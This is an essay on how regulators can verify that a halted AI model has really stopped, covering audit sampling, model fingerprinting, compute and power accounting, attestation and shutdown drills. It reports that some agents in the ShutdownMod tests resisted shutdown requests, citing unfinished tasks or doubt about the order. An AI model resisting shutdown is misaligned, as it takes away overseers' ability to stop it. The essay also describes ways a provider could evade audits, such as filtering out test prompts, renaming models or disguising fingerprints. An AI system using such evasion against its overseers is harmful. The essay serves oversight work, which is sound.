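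Official guidance barely covers any of this. Bengio and colleagues include interruptibility among ten principles for managing the risks of agents, and warn that no single company can make agents safe, because developers, cloud companies and the businesses that use agents share responsibility. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that lets them "come to a halt in a safe state", but it does not define a safe state for an agent with orders at several companies. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI and found binding requirements about stopping in only seven. None provided for stopping an agent in several places at once.

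According to Perez, the safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI contain no procedure for halting a model that is already running. Microsoft's 2022 Responsible AI Standard is more practical because it calls for developers to describe how they would turn off a feature and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint. Regulators could ask the same questions about each part of an agent, including tokens and scheduled jobs that its developer may never have considered part of the product.

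## Checking that a service has stopped

A single answer shows that a model is still running, but even many failed requests can't prove that it has stopped, because the next request, or one from a different account, might succeed. Willison's (2026) log of Fable 5's shutdown in June covered only his own account.

The error message he received showed only that Anthropic's system had refused his request. Software that sits in front of a model can return "not available" without contacting the model, so the model could in principle have gone on answering other requests.

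A regulator therefore needs several kinds of evidence. The AI Kill Switch Act, the U.S. House bill, allows for several but does not specify how much of each would be enough. The times in this table are rough estimates for a company that cooperates.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it misses | How soon | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's confirmation | A responsible person reports that the model is off | Mistakes and lies | Minutes to hours | None |
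| Requests from outside | The model still answers a particular account | Internal use, private addresses, copies | Minutes to days | An ordinary account |
| Provider logs and telemetry | Requests that reached the model, including from staff | Servers that keep no logs, altered records | Hours | The company's systems |
| Cloud billing and compute records | Which machines stayed in use | Which model they ran | Hours to days | The cloud company's records |
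| On-site inspection | Whether particular chips are running | Other buildings | Days | A legal right to enter |
| Hardware attestation | Which software and weights a machine has loaded | Machines outside the scheme | Seconds, once installed | Suitable chips and a list of approved models |

The company's own signed confirmation is still useful because it arrives first, and if it is false, the regulator has a much simpler case to prove.

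### How many requests to send

Suppose a company has switched off its model, but a fraction *p* of requests still gets through because a few servers never received the instruction. One randomly chosen request misses the leak with probability 1 − *p*. If an auditor sends *n* requests, and each has an independent chance of getting through, the probability that all of them miss it is:

(1 − p)^n

For a 95 percent chance of catching the leak, this has to be 0.05 or less. Solving for *n* gives:

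n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

| Share of requests getting through | Requests needed | Time at one request a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 29 | About half an hour |
| 1 percent | 299 | About 5 hours |
| 0.1 percent | 2,995 | About 2 days |
| 0.01 percent | 29,956 | About 3 weeks |

Dividing 3 by *p* gives almost the same numbers. An auditor can send many requests at once, so even the test in the last row doesn't have to take long.

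If all 299 requests fail, the auditor has learned only that a leak of 1 percent or more would probably have shown up. This does not make it 95 percent certain that the service is off. Smaller leaks can matter on a large service. If customers send 100 million requests a day, a leak of 0.1 percent lets 100,000 of them through.

The formula also fails when continued access depends on the account instead of varying between requests. If one account in 1,000 has kept its access, an auditor who sends 2,995 requests from a single account has tested only one account and has a 99.9 percent chance of missing the leak. Testing 2,995 accounts would solve this, but they would have to be a random sample of existing accounts, because newly opened ones might all be blocked while an old customer with a special contract still has access. No number of public requests can detect a private endpoint, which is an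 address that only one customer can reach.

After a halt order, a dishonest company could also refuse requests that looked like an audit and answer the rest. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, describe a provider that compares incoming prompts with known tests and sends the matches to a different model from the one its customers get. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) raises a similar concern about any test that relies on unusual queries. The company could easily spot a test like Willison's, which sent the word "hi" every minute. It would find it much harder to filter out ordinary-looking questions sent at irregular times from customers' accounts.

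### Recognizing a renamed model

A company could keep serving the halted model under another name, so an auditor cannot confirm that it has stopped just by checking that requests to the old name fail. Asking the model its name does not help much, because the company can instruct it to give a different one. When Cai and colleagues told three models to present themselves as Meta's LLaMA, this check became significantly less accurate.

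Researchers have developed better tests for a related fraud, in which a reseller charges for an expensive model and supplies a cheap one. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that uses questions about obscure numerical facts, near the limit of what a model can recall. A model will often repeat the same answer, even a wrong one, while other models answer differently. The auditor collects these answers from a trusted source and later compares them with the suspect service's answers. Across 16 commercial services, the method caught all 155 substitutions in the main test and raised no false alarms in 16 checks of the genuine model. The most expensive audit cost about $0.67, not counting the initial collection.

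The stored answers remain usable as long as the model version does. A regulator could therefore collect them for each major model before it had any reason to issue an order, when the company had no motive to cheat. After a halt, it could check whether the permitted model still gave the answers stored for it, and whether a supposedly new model gave the answers stored for the halted one.

This use is harder than the one Fang and colleagues tested. Their 155 cases left out switches from a cheap model to one in a more expensive tier, because a reseller has no reason to make them. A company evading a halt order might, by serving its banned flagship under the name of an older model. The method caught most such switches, but not all. Looking for a match with the halted model can also give ambiguous results. In a comparison of four models, each repeated its own recorded answers 84 to 93 percent of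 the time, and other models happened to give the same answers 44 to 79 percent of the time.

In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) ask a service for random digits or strings. Each model produces these with its own biases, so comparing the results with a library of known models can identify the substitute and estimate what share of requests it handles. If the library included the halted model, an auditor could look for it directly.

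*API-TAIL* (2026) requires the weights of the model that the company says it is serving. The auditor runs that model privately and measures how surprising each of the service's answers would be if the model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the method corrects for any shift shared by the whole batch. It then counts the answers that still look unusual.

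| Method | What the auditor needs | Substitutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Stored answers from the genuine model | All 155, with every request rerouted | 0 of 16 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Stored outputs from known models | 85 percent on average, with 30 percent of requests rerouted | 1.7 percent |
| *API-TAIL* | The permitted model's weights | At least 69 percent in 13 of 16 settings, with 10 percent of 200 requests rerouted | At most 6.9 percent |

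The rows are not directly comparable, because catching a partial substitution is much harder than catching a complete one. Zhang and colleagues' figure also covers only pairs of models that were different enough for their method to work. When Fang and colleagues ran that method on their own 16 services, it wrongly flagged four genuine models. The method may be sensitive to harmless differences in how companies run the same model.

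Closely related models are the hardest to tell apart. In one setting in *API-TAIL*, a previous release of the same model supplied a tenth of the answers, and the audit never detected it, even with 400 requests. When the older release supplied a quarter of the answers, a 200-request audit detected it 7 percent of the time. An auditor might have the same difficulty if a company lightly retrained a halted model. The company might also disguise the model deliberately. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate a stronger one's fingerprint.

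False alarms add up when a regulator repeats the test. At the highest false-alarm rate in the *API-TAIL* study, an honest company audited every day would have about an 88 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a month, assuming the audits were independent. An alarm is a good reason to demand the company's records, but not enough to justify a fine.

### Internal use and the company's records

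All of these tests need an address that accepts the auditor's requests. A company's researchers and internal agents can still use a halted model over a private network that outsiders cannot reach. One of the two OpenAI models in the July attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so the public could not have tested whether it was still running.

Downloaded copies are also hard to check. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* suggests that internet addresses, watermarks and tools that detect AI-written text could help authorities find a rogue system. These methods might find a copy that was attacking websites or publishing text, but probably not one working quietly on a private computer.

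The provider's logs are the best starting point for checking internal use. An auditor can search them for any request that reached the halted model after the deadline, whether it came from a customer, an employee or a scheduled job. To catch a renamed model, the auditor should check which weights file each server loaded rather than rely on the name in the log.

The company under investigation keeps these logs, and they will not show any server that it has left out of its logging system. An auditor can partly test for such gaps by sending requests to models that are still allowed and checking that every request is logged. This tests only the public service, so a separate internal cluster might still have no logs.

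Automated monitoring of agents' actions is less reliable than counting requests. In one Anthropic evaluation, the monitor missed 20 of 40 simulated attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). A lack of alerts is therefore weak evidence that all agents have stopped.

### Accounting for the computers

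A cloud company's bills and usage records are useful evidence because the AI developer does not control them. If the developer has given up the machines that ran a halted model, the charges for them should end, but the bill may look the same as before if the developer has reused those machines for another model.

Compute accounting goes further because it is meant to cover all the work a data center did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes it as a way to check that nobody is secretly training a large model. The operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and inspectors verify the entries, for example by running some of the declared work again. The operator then has to show that the unexplained chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip running for one hour) are too few for a violation.

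The method works less well for a halted model, because answering questions takes far less computing power than training. Suppose a data center has 1,000 chips, or 24,000 chip-hours a day, and inspectors can account for 98 percent of those hours. The remaining 480 chip-hours would be of little use for training a leading model. But if a halted model runs on eight chips, each copy needs only 192 chip-hours a day, so two copies could run around the clock on the unexplained chip-hours.

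Measurements of electrical power have a similar limit. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) uses a meter outside the chips to find the regular rhythm of training in a data center whose operator claims to be running only finished models. The method detected most hidden training runs within a day. The most successful disguise avoided detection for a day about one time in seven, but it needed 93 percent more computation to train an equally good model. These measurements would be useful evidence of whether a data center had obeyed an order to stop training, but they would not show which finished model it was running.

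Power readings can help confirm that a whole site is off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also suggests thermal imaging, cameras and visits to check that chips are unplugged. Inspectors should measure power at the equipment itself rather than rely on a utility's record that it disconnected the building, because data centers can run on backup power. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) cites two recent events in which data centers kept running this way after losing their connection to the grid.

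Inspectors can check only the buildings they know about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes looking for hidden sites through equipment suppliers' documents, news reports and social media, and visiting data centers during construction to check for concealed rooms. This work takes far too long to leave until an emergency order is issued. Colgan and colleagues likewise list finding an agent's hardware among the main obstacles to cutting its power.

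### Hardware attestation

Attestation lets a chip report what it is running in a way that its owner cannot easily fake. Cai and colleagues tested a version that uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the processor. The hardware calculates and signs a hash of the software and weights. The hash is a short code that changes if any part of the software or weights changes, but not if the model is renamed. An auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with an approved one.

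The auditor should work from a list of permitted models. A list of banned ones would be easy to evade, since changing a single number in a halted model's weights would give it a new hash.

The slowdown seems acceptable. On one Nvidia H100 chip, Cai and colleagues found that protection reduced total output by about 15 percent when the chip handled one request at a time, but by less than 3 percent when it handled 64 at once. They considered adoption the main barrier. Providers have to install the right hardware, agree to attestation and give auditors a reliable way to obtain the correct hashes.

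A signed report from one machine also doesn't show what the others are doing. To prove that a halted model was running nowhere in a data center, the operator would need reports covering every chip there. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes combining receipts for every workload until they add up to the site's full capacity. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that chips could sign certificates stating how large a workload was or how many hours a device had been active. Such records could account for the gap of 480 chip-hours in the earlier example, but not for chips kept outside the scheme.

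### Shutdown drills

A regulator can gather some of the most useful evidence before it ever issues an order, by having companies rehearse one. A drill could measure:

- how long each route to the model keeps answering, including the company's own service and every cloud service that offers it;
- what share of test requests succeeds after the company reports that the model is off;
- whether agents carry on through fallback models, queued jobs or unexpired access tokens;
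- how many transactions remain unfinished;
- which permitted services go down by mistake;
- how long it takes to restore everything.

The company could test a shutdown without taking a popular model offline. It could install a small test model on the same servers and cloud services, give a random sample of customers access to it, and then order staff, without warning, to stop it. The auditor would learn which routes exist and could collect fingerprints of the company's other models at the same time. Because a test model would attract little traffic, the company would need a separate test of whether its fallback model could handle a sudden rush of users.

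Drills for agents should include testing how the model itself responds to a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts such a request partway through recordings of agents at work and tests what the model does next. It covers six scenarios and seven models, including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using coding tests and logs from real developers. Agents that did not comply gave reasons such as wanting to finish the task or doubting that the request was genuine.

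Doubt about a halt order is sometimes justified, so a good drill would mix real orders with forged ones and count how often the model rejects a real order or follows a forged one. The controls outside the model would still need to be tested, even if the model made no mistakes.

Companies have published some of their procedures. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set up an AI monitor that alerts staff to dangerous behavior by an agent. According to Axios, staff must then pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false, a rule specific enough to test in a drill. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but that doesn't establish how quickly staff could have stopped about 1,200 agents. The company eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

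Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can halt one request, one agent or a company's whole account, and blocks the credentials an agent needs. MuleSoft says the halt holds "even if the agent tries to evade it". A customer could check that claim by trying an old token after activating the switch.

In October, Curi (2026) reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies were planning for the aftermath of a catastrophe. Their exercises were meant to prepare executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies for a public and political backlash, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic prepare for public backlash after catastrophic AI event* (2026). These exercises may help a company communicate in a crisis, but they do not test whether engineers can turn off a model.

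*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recommends that AI companies, computing providers and government agencies hold regular tabletop simulations, in which staff talk through their response to an imagined emergency. These can reveal that nobody knows whom to call at a cloud company outside working hours, but only a technical test will show that a server keeps running after a stop command. Companies could also record how long a change takes to reach all users when they restrict a feature in a live service, as Google did in February 2024 when it paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people.

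Rules for AI lag behind those for European trading firms, which must test their shutdown arrangements every year. In discussing the latest American proposals, Bureau of AI asks whether anyone has ever tested the shutdown procedure. The AI Kill Switch Act would give CISA 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting down AI systems. Those standards could specify how often to hold drills, who should send the test requests and which results companies should report.
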